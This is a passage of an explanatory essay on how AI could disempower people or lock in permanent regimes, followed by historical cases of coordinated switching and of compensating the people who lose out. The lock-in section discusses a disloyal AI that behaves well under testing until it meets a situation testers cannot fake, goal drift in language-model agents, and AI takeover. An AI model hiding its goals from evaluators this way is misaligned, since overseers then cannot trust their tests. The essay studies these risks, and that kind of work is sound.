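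The changes can then reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for laws that let them use more of it, which makes them richer still. Fixing one problem may also create another. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they depend for that income on a government that no longer needs their taxes. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably and still vote but have little say over where society is going. In the worse one, AI companies and agents outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet their basic needs.

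*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, connects this argument to everyday delegation. It suggests that competition could favour teams of people and AI that work faster than people alone, even if their work doesn't reflect human values. It also cautions that deferring to an AI is not harmful in itself, but becomes harmful if people end up with a distorted view of the world or with judgements that aren't really their own.

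Oil states are suggestive evidence, but they don't show that a government will neglect people as soon as it can do without their taxes. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them well because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that even Norway still needs people to run its offices and staff its army. That may be true, but then their central claim is still untested in any country.

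### Would people let it happen?

One objection is that people who can no longer live on wages could live on shares in AI companies. This would protect their incomes only as long as the state protected their property. Governments have seized property before, so ownership also depends on people keeping some power over the state.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, argues that handing control to AI might be an improvement. Human decision-makers can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so refusing to hand over decisions to an AI that reliably served people could be a grave mistake. This is a fair warning against treating every transfer of control as a loss. However, Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on AI disobeying, since an AI that faithfully served a tobacco company would help it sell more cigarettes.

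The post also argues that a gradual danger leaves time to respond, because people will understand the problem better once it begins and may have powerful AI to help them. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking signs of the problem, such as AI's share of the economy and the share of major company decisions that AI makes. But people who wait may see the problem clearly only after they have lost the means to act on it, as when a city starts to regulate holiday lets after investors have bought whole streets.

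*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises such scenarios on sociological grounds for including the feedback that makes things worse but leaving out the feedback that would slow the decline. People who lose jobs or status organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and as American screenwriters did when they went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier groups. Jedlička also doubts that the outcome would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI and protect workers in very different ways.

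This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be as uniform and permanent as Kulveit and colleagues suggest. But Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' effect was often short-lived, and resistance depends on leverage that AI may weaken. The screenwriters could bargain because the studios still needed their scripts. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could help governments predict and suppress unrest. If AI has either effect, people will find it easiest to change course while employers and governments still need their cooperation.

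## How temporary power could become permanent

Nicholas I allowed Russia very few railways for thirty years. Then he died during a war his army was losing, and his son built many more. Governments have always eventually fallen or changed course, often because of events like a ruler's death or a military defeat. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI could remove the usual causes of change, making it feasible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They say much less about how likely this is.

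### Why regimes end

Finnveden and colleagues list four things that have ended past regimes. MacAskill (2025), in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, adds leaders' own mistakes.

| Cause | Example | How AGI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | New leaders changed Soviet and Chinese communism | AI systems don't age, and new medicine might stop people from ageing |
| Foreign rivals | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | One power might become too strong to challenge |
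| Rebellion | Opponents deposed Sultan Selim III in 1807 | AI soldiers and police might never change sides |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | Rulers could control new inventions, and major inventions might run out |
| Error | Russia fought the Crimean War with few railways | AI advisers could forecast and plan better |

Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would last only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most would soon fall for some other reason. Permanent rule therefore depends heavily on preventing rebellion, because a ruler who can't trust his army is in danger however long he might live. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones.

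### Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty

Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the world locked in at a certain time if its long-run fate is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. They judge this uncertainty by what an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours could predict. Suppose that before a war she gives each of five constitutions a 20 per cent chance of governing the world in the long run, and after it she gives one of them 96 per cent and the others 1 per cent each. The war has locked in that constitution, even if it takes another fifty years to come into force.

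The philosopher Toby Ord described lock-in as making key aspects of civilisation almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it depends on who counts as able to make the change. For example, an AI system built to dislike amendments might have the power to pass one but never do so. They admit that their own definition has the drawback of treating a dictator's whim and a thoughtful society's settled view alike if both are equally unlikely to change.

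Lock-in can also be good. People might want to protect basic human rights permanently, or build an institution that only a vote could change.

### How AI could preserve a constitution

The argument begins with the claim that an AGI could store values exactly. A written constitution leaves gaps, and its writers won't always be there to fill them. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible, whose writers we can't ask about moral problems that new technology has created. But people could train an AGI on a constitution, discuss hundreds of hard cases with it, and store the result. Later generations could then ask it what the constitution requires.

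Computers can keep such a system intact by storing several copies of each digit and using the majority value. If each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong between checks, a majority of three copies will be wrong about three times in a million, and a majority of five about once in a hundred million. This works only if the errors are independent. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would keep copies all over the world.

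Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. Ord put the risk of a natural disaster that ends or permanently cripples human civilisation at about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilisation would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years, so the argument works only if AI systems are hardier than people. Finnveden and colleagues think they would be. The main global danger from an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption is dust that blocks the sun and kills crops, but computers can run on nuclear power.

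The next step is to keep later systems loyal. An AI system that governs for centuries has to keep learning as the world changes, and this might alter its values. The institution could therefore check its working systems against the original. Suppose the constitution guarantees free elections, and 300 years later someone proposes to replace voting with brain scans. The institution starts several unaltered copies of the original AGI, explains the proposal to each in a different way, and lets them debate it. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

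If the copies can't agree, the institution can choose a safe compromise and keep its systems away from the question in future. A very cautious institution could also stop all research in philosophy, or even all technological progress. That might protect its values but leave it unable to escape the Earth before the sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

Finally, AI systems would enforce the constitution. They would run the army, the police and the power stations, so a strike or mutiny by people could not bring the institution down. In the extreme case, a separate AI system would watch each person all the time. Finnveden and colleagues note that in 2022, renting computing power probably similar to or greater than a human brain's cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 per person per year. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade, so ten years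 later this surveillance might cost between $300 and $15,000 per person per year. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

### What the argument assumes

The most important assumption is that people can reliably align an AGI to a written constitution, so that it understands the text as they intended and aims to enforce it. Nobody yet knows how to do this. Finnveden and colleagues think it is probably achievable with enough time and effort, partly because the task is easier than the one AI companies face. The AGI needs only human-level ability, and it can be slow and expensive because a dominant institution could ban faster rivals.

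Testing may not be enough, because a disloyal AI system could behave well until it sees something its testers cannot fake, such as the factors of an enormous number that nobody has managed to factorise. The institution would then have to watch the system closely in any unfamiliar situation or read its intentions from its internal workings. If alignment fails altogether, Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems with other goals to take over, and their takeover could be just as permanent.

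Experiments on current AI agents give some evidence of how well they keep to their goals. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal in a simulated stock-trading job and then exposed them to competing objectives or to long periods of work on a subsidiary goal. All the agents drifted to some extent, more often by failing to sell unsuitable shares than by buying them. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that newer agents kept to their goal well under pressure, but often drifted when they took over from weaker agents that had already done so.

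The improvement between the two studies supports Finnveden and colleagues' optimism, but the second result shows a weakness in their scheme. A restarted copy of the original AGI knows only what later systems tell it about the world, and it might pick up their mistakes along with the facts. Giving different copies different accounts would help only if the accounts did not share a slant.

The argument also assumes that one institution or coalition has far more economic and military power than anyone else. MacAskill thinks this may not be necessary. Two countries could each build armies of AI systems that obey a treaty between the two countries, provided each could inspect the other's systems. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that everyone keeps whatever they hold, especially if people settle other star systems.

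Finnveden and colleagues consider the steps on storage and defence solid, but they are less certain about those on alignment and drift. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about a society that lasts millions of years on Earth and is willing to stagnate.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can secure their power for only ten years. They use those years to make it very likely that they will stay for another 20, and then use the 20 to secure another 40. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. The decisive moment could therefore come well before anyone knows how to make power permanent.

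Whether the leaders succeed depends on how fast the risk of overthrow falls. A regime's chance of surviving several periods is the product of its chances of surviving each one. If the risk is always 10 per cent, the chance of surviving 20 periods is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each period, the chance is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which never falls below about 81 per cent.

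| Risk of overthrow in each period | Survives 20 periods | Survives 100 periods | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 12% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| 10%, then halves each time | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Halves each time, but never falls below 1% | 70% | 31% | 0% |
| 10% divided by the number of the period (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%...) | 69% | 59% | 0% |

A regime can last forever only if its future risks add up to a finite total. When the risk halves each time, the total is 20 percentage points. In the last row, the risk also shrinks towards zero, but so slowly that the total grows without limit, so the regime eventually falls.

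The halving is therefore the assumption that needs defending. Finnveden and colleagues give some reasons to expect the risk to fall. The institution would learn to build more stable AI systems, and once it had paid for inspections and surveillance, extra security might be cheap. But practice at stopping coups would not fix a flaw that every copy of the AGI shares. If such a flaw kept the risk at 1 per cent or more, the regime would eventually collapse, as the third row shows. Neither work estimates how fast the risk would fall.

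Yet a regime could last an extremely long time even if the risk never halved. In MacAskill's example, each period is twice as long as the one before, so 20 of them last more than ten million years. With a constant 10 per cent risk of losing power in each period, the leaders would have a 12 per cent chance of ruling for all that time.

### When a stopgap is in force

Rulers might begin this process without wanting to rule forever. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if AGI made wars and shifts of power much more frequent, leaders might have to make society far more stable just to stay in power for their own lifetimes. MacAskill adds that surveillance installed to keep a government in power could also stop terrorists from making biological weapons, which would give the government a respectable reason to install it.

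Institutional lag makes this more dangerous. Suppose riots break out when robots first enter police work. Parliament needs five years to write a proper law on who commands them, so the government issues an emergency decree that puts them under the interior minister. In the third year, engineers learn how to make the robots permanently loyal. The minister is still their only legal commander, and he can order the engineers to make them loyal to his office. An expiry date in the decree would help only if someone other than the minister could enforce it. If a century of technology arrived in a decade, engineers might learn how to do this within months of the decree, and Parliament would have even less chance of finishing its law first.

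A temporary arrangement may become permanent even if nobody would have chosen to keep it. Finnveden and colleagues describe a gentler version, in which people first stabilize society and then spend centuries deciding what to do with it. This is safe only if the temporary arrangement lets them change their minds.

### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, criticised an earlier version of the argument in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, objecting that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but it still "consistently rots".

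*AGI and Lock-in*, published a year later, partly answers this by suggesting that an institution could restart its original AGI, whereas a firm can't bring back its founders to overrule the current board. But an old program often stops working because the systems around it have changed, even though its code is intact. A perfectly preserved constitution could become useless in the same way, unless the institution reinterprets it, which risks drift, or stops the world from changing.

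Hanson also doubted that any single power would take over, since immortal beings can compete indefinitely. He thought the only scenario in the book that came close to producing a takeover was one AI system suddenly outgrowing everyone else. MacAskill's later essay relies less on such a leap. It argues that during an intelligence explosion even a small lead could soon become decisive, and that treaties or strong defences could make the balance between several powers permanent. This broadens the argument, but each route depends on its own conditions. A treaty, for example, would require countries to let rivals inspect their military AI systems, and in 1946 the Soviet Union and the United States could not agree on inspecting uranium plants.

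Hanson wrote that even a power that ruled the Earth would meet rival alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so nothing would last for ever. Finnveden and colleagues accept this exception. It matters little in practice, because a bad government that lasted a billion years would still do great harm.

MacAskill had proposed a long period of reflection before humanity makes any irreversible choice, and rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson's most useful warning was his reply that a central power strong enough to enforce these measures could itself lock in the world's values, and faster than competition would. An authority created to prevent lock-in would need many of the same tools as one trying to cause it, so it matters a great deal who could remove its leaders.

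### Constant change and human resistance

History so far has been a record of almost constant change, which seems to count against any prediction of permanence. MacAskill answers that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always settles in one slot. This comparison shows only that change can end. A roulette wheel stops because of friction, so anyone predicting permanence would also have to identify something that would slow history down.

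A reader's comment on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better...?*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, suggests that changes in technology, the economy and population cause much of the change in values and institutions. If technology, the economy and population change more slowly after a burst of very rapid progress, values and institutions should too. This is plausible, but people also change their minds because of arguments, religious revivals or boredom with their parents' opinions, all of which can happen without new technology.

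Finnveden and colleagues argue more generally that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a chance of one in 1,000 a year, the probability is 63 per cent after a thousand years and over 99 per cent after five thousand. But this assumes that such states exist, which is the point in dispute.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *Liberalism Forever* that writers on lock-in underestimate the institutions that have helped liberal societies endure despite similar predictions of crisis. They think the case for markets and democracy largely holds even with advanced AI and space settlement. Past success is a good reason to trust elections and competition while they work. It is less reassuring if a ruler comes to power with an army that can't disobey him, because lock-in would begin by disabling those institutions.

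Jedlička, writing in August 2026, criticised scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI without much resistance. The criticism also applies to the early stages of escape velocity, when a regime still depends on people, though he did not direct it at *AGI and Lock-in*. He thinks the expectation of AGI could itself provoke conflict large enough to redirect or stop its development, a possibility he calls a "social singularity". Suppose resistance raised the risk of overthrow in the first period from 10 per cent to 50. Even if the risk then halved in each later period, the regime's chance of lasting for ever would fall from 81 per cent to 29.

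That is a big reduction, but 29 per cent is still alarming. Jedlička also acknowledges that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, delay change for decades or even settle a society's path permanently. And people whose jobs depend on AI companies might defend the new order against those who have lost out because of it.

### A third of the variance

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds, which gives a variance of 2,500. If events before 2100 moved the odds to about 79 to 21 in either direction, the variance would fall to about 1,660, a drop of roughly a third. Much would still be undecided in 2100, but people would have noticeably less influence over the outcome than they do now.

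He attributes most of the fall to causes such as a concentration of power or AI systems that enforce a constitution, rather than to human extinction or an AI takeover. He bases the estimate on several judgements. He cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. He thinks advanced AI would more likely than not cause explosive growth in technology and industry, and puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at more than one in three. He argues that such an explosion would probably concentrate power, and that people who gain power usually try to keep it.

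History supports the last step well. The earlier steps are forecasts, and MacAskill gives no calculation that leads from them to his figure of one third. Someone who accepted all his forecasts about AI but expected the risk of overthrow to stop falling at 1 per cent could reasonably choose a much lower figure.

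## How groups switch together

Many poor arrangements have no ruler or industry defending them, and most people would gain if everybody switched at once. These arrangements persist because, as with the firms in the switching game, nobody will risk going first. Groups have escaped such traps several times, sometimes within days.

### Lowering the threshold

In that game, call a firm's payoff *K* if it keeps the old rule (3), *S* if both firms switch (5) and *F* if it switches alone (0). A firm that puts the chance of its partner switching at *p* should switch when

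*p* > (*K* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

An organiser can lower this threshold from its original 0.6 by changing any of the three numbers.

| Change to the game | Switching threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
| The new rule is worth 6 instead of 5 | 0.5 |
| A fee makes the old rule worth 2 instead of 3 | 0.4 |
| Every firm that switches gets a subsidy of 1 | 0.4 |
| A firm that switches alone gets 2 | 0.33 |
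| A firm that switches alone gets 3 | 0 |

Suppose a trade association promises 2 to any firm that switches when its partner doesn't. Switching is now worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which exceeds 3 when *p* is above one third. At even odds, a firm expects 3.5 from switching, so it switches. If both firms switch, the association pays nothing. The subsidy of 1 lowers the threshold less and costs the association 2 when it works.

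A conditional pledge can remove the risk. Each firm promises to switch on 1 March if the other signs the same promise. If both sign, each gets 5. If only one signs, its promise lapses and it keeps its 3, so signing can't leave it worse off. Someone trustworthy has to collect the signatures and announce the result. Each firm must also believe that the other will keep its promise, though neither gains by breaking it once the other has switched.

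In a larger group, an organiser doesn't need everyone to agree to switch. Zeppini, Frenken and Kupers (2014), in *Thresholds Models of Technological Transitions*, consider a population of people who deal with one another in random pairs. Two partners get *a* each if both use the old technology, *b* each if both use the new one, and nothing if they don't match. Adopting the new technology costs *c*. Once the share of people using it passes (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b*), everyone else does better by switching too. If *a* is 1, *b* is 4 and *c* is 2, the tipping point is 0.6, so among 100 firms about 60 have to switch together. Halving the cost of switching reduces this to about 40.

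A group might also cross the tipping point by luck if its members occasionally experiment, but the wait could be very long. If at least six of ten firms must switch in the same year, and each independently has a one in ten chance of trying in any given year, enough of them would switch together about once in 7,000 years.

Firms that want to switch may wait even when they can watch each other do it. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1985 that this happens because firms are unsure what the others want. If firm A knows that firm B would like the new rule, A can safely go first, since B will gain by following. If A thinks there is an even chance that B prefers the old rule, A waits, and B may be waiting for the same reason. Talking openly would help, because two firms that both want the change have no reason to lie about it.

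### The gauge change of 1886

By the early 1880s nearly all American railways outside the South used the standard gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, while most southern track was 5 feet wide. Where the two gauges met, workers hoisted each wagon off its wheels and put another set underneath. The Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway spent $33,355 on this in 1885, about a fifth of its net income.

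*Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) explains why a railway could not solve the problem alone. If a line at the edge of the South converted by itself, the break in gauge would only move to the line's other end. If an interior line did so, it would create a second break. Suppose conversion costs each line 10. Converting alone, the outer line would save 6 on its local traffic and lose 4 overall, while the interior line would lose 15. If both converted, each would save 16 and come out 6 ahead. This is the same switching game as before, except that one line loses more than the other by going first.

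Most of the southern railways could organise a joint move through a cartel they already belonged to, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, which had formed in 1875 to keep freight rates up. At its convention in July 1885, the member railways decided to convert the following year, and in February they committed to doing so on 31 May and 1 June 1886. Two lines connecting the South to the Midwest had already converted, in 1881 and 1885, so the others had a method to copy.

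Crews spent the preceding weeks preparing the track and altering some engines and wagons. Traffic stopped on the evening of 30 May. Over the next two days, workers moved one rail three inches inwards along about 13,000 miles of track. The new gauge was 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the standard for trains to run on both. Gross estimates that the work cost at least $1.2 million. The Cincinnati line spent about 1.6 times the annual direct cost of its breaks in gauge, so it could expect to recover the money in less than two years.

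The railways seem to have kept most of the gains. Gross examined the cartel's records of goods sent from four northern ports to 13 southern cities. On the shortest route, about 500 miles long, rail traffic rose by about 50 per cent and steamship traffic fell by about 30 per cent. The effect was weaker on longer journeys, where the break in gauge had been a smaller part of the cost. But freight rates hardly changed, and total shipments grew no faster on the short routes than on the long ones. By the end of June, shares in the Louisville & Nashville, the largest southern railway, had returned 17 percentage points more than would be expected from the market's movements.

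Gross argues that the cartel helped make the conversion possible by arranging meetings and by keeping rates high. If competition had forced rates down to cost, the savings would have gone to the railways' customers, and each line in the example above would have spent 10 and recovered nothing. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the South needed a cartel. Gross accepts that Southern railways might have converted anyway, though perhaps later and less abruptly. Railways elsewhere in the country had already given up several other gauges. Customers who got faster service at the old price still had some reason to complain, since the cartel that arranged the switch also set the price.

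### Sweden changes sides

A driver who switches to the other side of the road alone risks his life. The political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996) recounts in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* that a religious party in Pakistan, where people drive on the left, once told the pious to drive on the right. The party withdrew the instruction within two weeks, after several serious accidents.

Sweden also drove on the left, unlike the rest of continental Europe. A government bill describes the long debate over changing sides (Kungl. Maj:t, 1963). Official committees recommended the change in 1935, 1940 and 1954. In 1945 one chamber of parliament voted for it and the other against. In an advisory referendum in October 1955, 82.9 per cent of voters chose to stay on the left and 15.5 per cent chose the right.

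Most of the Swedes who voted in 1955 thought that driving on the right would be better, but not by enough to justify the trouble of switching, and they had a reasonable case. The 1954 committee's main argument for changing was that traffic across the border was growing fast, having nearly doubled between 1952 and 1954. But the committee thought that neither side was technically better, and it could connect only 49 of the 32,706 road accidents that police investigated in 1953 with Sweden's driving on a different side from its neighbours. It also expected a change to cause more accidents in that generation and fewer in later ones.

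The Swedish government's 1963 bill proposed switching traffic from the left side of the road to the right in 1967, with a special commission to run the switch. The estimated cost was about 400 million kronor, up from an earlier estimate of 200 million for a switch in 1959. Bus and tram companies had complained that they would gain nothing and should not have to pay. The bill offered compensation for costs directly caused by the switch, funded by a temporary vehicle tax. The owner of a small car would pay 40 kronor a year for four years.

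Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967. The authorities kept all non-essential traffic off the roads from 1 a.m. to 6 a.m., and for longer in Stockholm and Malmö. At 4.45 a.m., according to The Local, a Swedish news site, every vehicle still on the road stopped, crossed slowly to the other side and stopped again. A radio broadcast announced the change at 5 a.m.

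According to Popular Science, 1,077 people died on Swedish roads in 1967, compared with 1,313 in 1965, and 57 per cent of Swedes approved of the change afterwards. The fall in deaths is weak evidence about which side is safer, because Sweden had brought in other traffic rules at the same time and deaths later gradually rose again. The change in opinion suggests that people may dislike the prospect of a switch and still prefer the result, especially once they have paid for it. This is a reason not to treat one early vote as final, though it doesn't settle whether a government should overrule four-fifths of the voters.

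### Pledges against footbinding

For centuries, many Chinese parents bound their daughters' feet from the age of about six to eight, bending the toes under and wrapping the foot so tightly that it grew to only about four inches long. Binding was agonising, left women crippled and killed some girls. Parents who opposed it often did it anyway, because they believed nobody respectable would marry a woman with natural feet. The Manchu rulers tried to ban the practice in 1665, with severe penalties, and failed. A family that obeyed the ban while others did not would have spoiled its daughter's chance of marriage.

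In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise provided husbands for girls who might not have found them otherwise because their feet were unbound. Other reformers copied the pledge, and a Chinese society founded in Shanghai in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. Reformers also explained the harm binding did and pointed out that women in the rest of the world did not bind their feet.

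Mackie uses a diagram by the economist Thomas Schelling to show how the pledges and the publicity worked together. Suppose 100 families marry among themselves, and the value of binding a daughter's feet or leaving them natural depends on how many other families have given up binding. Binding becomes more valuable as it gets rarer, because it gives a girl more of an advantage among families that still want it, but the value of natural feet rises faster.

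| Other families that have given up binding | Value of binding | Value of natural feet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −20 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | 30 | 40 |

When every family binds its daughters' feet, each gets a payoff of 0. Once more than 20 other families have stopped, a family that leaves its daughters' feet natural is better off than it was when everyone practiced binding. Once more than 40 have stopped, every remaining family gains by stopping too. If publicity about the harm lowers the value of binding by 5 and raises that of natural feet by 5, this tipping point falls from 40 to 20, and an association that already has 25 families can bring in all the rest.

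Mackie's own diagram suggests that families could still gain by breaking the pledge once the association was large enough to benefit its members, although he thinks the temptation disappears at that point. With 30 families in the association, natural feet are worth 10 and binding is worth 15. It therefore mattered that the pledge was public and that breaking it would damage a family's honour.

Footbinding had lasted for about a thousand years, but in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, it ended within a generation. According to the survey that Mackie cites, 99 per cent of women there had bound feet in 1889, 94 per cent in 1899 and none in 1919. These figures presumably describe successive groups of girls, since older women could not easily undo the damage.

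Mackie reports a different explanation by the anthropologist Hill Gates. She found that binding was more common where girls could work sitting down, for example by making cloth at home, and argued that it declined when factory goods replaced this work. The people she surveyed almost never remembered any campaign against binding. Mackie replies that the societies may have influenced villagers indirectly, through the example of the elite. He also argues that general modernisation can't explain the timing, because binding ended in the cities well before other marriage customs changed much.

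The pledges against footbinding probably had a considerable effect among city families and converts, but there is little evidence that they reached the countryside. The two explanations can also be combined. If factory cloth made a daughter with bound feet less useful at home, it reduced the value of binding, so fewer families had to give it up before the rest would follow.

Mackie wanted campaigners in Africa to use the same kind of pledge against female genital cutting. He cites a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students, in which 60 per cent of the women and 58 per cent of the men wanted to abolish the practice. Yet 66 per cent of the women and 50 per cent of the men planned to have it done to their daughters. That looks very much like the switching game, though university students are not typical parents.

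### How large a minority

An organiser who can't get a majority to sign may hope that a determined minority will be enough. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested this with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired partners saw a picture of a face and each named it without consulting the other. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody knew the size of the group or saw what other pairs had chosen.

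Each group soon settled on a name. The researchers then added their own people, who always used a different name. In the five groups where these committed members made up less than 25 per cent, the new name failed to spread, and on average only 6 per cent of the other players were using it at the end. In the five groups where they made up between 25 and 31 per cent, most of the others adopted it. In one comparison between two groups, a single extra committed member was enough to make the new name spread.

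A quarter of the group can get the rest to switch to a new name even when the two names are equally good. Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which each person remembers about 12 recent rounds and chooses the name that was more common in them. If a quarter of the group is committed to the new name and nobody else uses it, about one person in 70 will by chance have met it at least seven times in 12. If only 15 per cent is committed, the proportion is about one in 1,500. Each convert makes the new name more common for everyone else, so a slightly larger minority is much more likely to start a chain of conversions.

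The experiment is good evidence that tipping points exist, but the figure of 25 per cent is specific to this game, and Centola and colleagues say they don't expect it to be universal. Their model gives a smaller figure for people with short memories and a slightly larger one for people attached to the old convention. Earlier theories and case studies had suggested anything from 10 to 40 per cent. The figures for the language models that played a similar game with letters varied even more.

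Laws and industries also differ from names in ways that the model leaves out. A player could freely change the name he used, and nobody made a living from the old one. If a quarter of Swedish drivers had moved to the right, they would have caused crashes, and a quarter of the southern railways might only have created more breaks in gauge. In a parliament, a determined quarter loses the vote unless it finds allies. A committed minority could also spread a worse convention in the same way. Centola and colleagues mention research on commentators whom the Chinese government encourages to steer online discussion.

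### Why these moves worked

In all three historical cases, people could see the alternative working somewhere else. Trains ran on standard gauge across most of the United States, Sweden's neighbours drove on the right, and women abroad had natural feet. This gave the organisers a specific replacement to propose. Without one, a group can agree that its present rule is bad, but its members can't sign a pledge until they have chosen a new one.

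People could also tell whether enough others were going to switch. The railways and the Swedish government each set a date for everyone to switch, the simplest solution when a partial switch would be useless or dangerous. The Chinese societies had no single date, but they could count their members. A few hundred families who married among themselves could begin without waiting for the rest of the country.

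Somebody also had the means to organise the switch, though power alone was not enough. The Manchu emperors had far more power than the missionaries, but their 1665 ban on footbinding threatened individual families without changing what other families would accept in a bride. The republican government's 1912 ban was more successful in many places, after reformers had won over much of the educated public. In Sweden, successive committees recommended switching to driving on the right for decades before a government was willing to do it.

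The losers had little power to stop any of these changes. Swedish companies received compensation. Women whose feet were already bound may have found it harder to marry as the pledges spread, but they could not stop the change for younger girls. Mackie describes something similar in a Sudanese village that adopted a less severe form of genital cutting around 1969. Some older girls there remained unmarried while their younger sisters and cousins found husbands. The steamship companies lost traffic to the southern railways even though both belonged to the same cartel. If the steamship companies had owned a few essential miles of track, they could have kept the old gauge there and made the whole conversion much less useful.

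## How opposition from those who would lose is overcome

If a steamship company had been able to block the gauge change of 1886, the railways could have offered to compensate it for the traffic it would lose. But the company would have had to trust them to keep paying after it had moved its rails and had nothing left to bargain with.

### Why losers refuse a good offer

At a hypothetical port, new cranes would save the employers 25 a year and cost the dockworkers 10 a year in lost work. The employers promise to pay the dockworkers 12 a year, which would leave both sides better off. Without the cranes, a strike would cost the employers 30 a year. With them, a strike would cost only 8, because a few foremen could run the cranes. The employers would then save money by breaking their promise. They might still pay up to 8 to avoid a strike, but that is less than the 10 the dockworkers lose. The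 dockworkers expect this and refuse the cranes, so the two sides together give up 15 a year.

Economists call this inability to make a binding promise a *commitment problem*. It also explains why the promise of a pension could not persuade the partly entrenched ruler to accept a new technology. Paying the dockworkers everything in advance does not solve the problem, because they cannot make a binding promise either. They could take the money and still strike against the cranes.

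A court can solve the problem if it will punish a breach. If breaking the contract cost the employers another 5 a year in damages, the total cost would be 13, so they would keep paying 12. The employers can also pay in instalments as the dockworkers keep their side of the bargain, which leaves neither side much to gain by breaking it. But courts cannot enforce some bargains, as American employers found when they tried to settle with workers over accidents.

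### Compensation for injured workers

In 1900 an American worker hurt by a machine usually had to prove that his employer was negligent. The employer could avoid paying by showing that the worker had known of the danger and kept working, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the injured man was partly to blame. Workers' compensation replaced these lawsuits with a fixed scale of benefits. The employer pays for any injury at work, whoever was at fault, and the worker gives up the right to sue.

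By 1920 legislatures in 43 of the 48 states had passed a workers' compensation law, nearly all of them since 1911. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States*, explain why employers, who had done well under the old rules, came to support the new ones. From 1885 to 1910 reformers and unions mostly tried to take away the legal defences employers could use in court. The number of states with laws limiting those defences outside the railways rose from seven in 1900 to 23 by 1911. Judges also became less friendly to employers. Washington State's supreme court decided in 1905 that a machine that had caused an accident must have lacked the necessary safeguards. By 1910 liability insurance for a new, well-equipped plant there had risen from 45 cents to $1.50 per $100 of wages.

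Suppose lawsuits by injured workers cost a sawmill $1,000 a year, and no-fault benefits would cost it $1,800. The owner would oppose switching to no-fault. But if new liability laws raised the cost of lawsuits to $1,500, and slightly lower wages covered $400 of the benefits, no-fault would cost him $1,400 and he would support it. He would also no longer fear a single verdict large enough to close the mill.

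| Group | What it gained | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Predictable costs and fewer quarrels with workers | Their defences in court |
| Union members | Higher and more certain benefits | The right to sue |
| Other workers | Insurance they could not easily buy for themselves | The right to sue, and some pay |
| Insurers | $114 million a year in new premiums by 1920 | About $41.5 million a year in liability premiums |

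Benefits as a share of payroll rose by 75 to 200 per cent, according to the Independent Institute's summary of Fishback and Kantor's research. Wages fell by about 2.2 per cent in coal mining and 1.6 per cent in lumber, but by only 0.3 per cent in the building trades. The clearest losers were the few families who would have won large awards in court. They accounted for between 3 and 15 per cent of cases in the states with suitable records.

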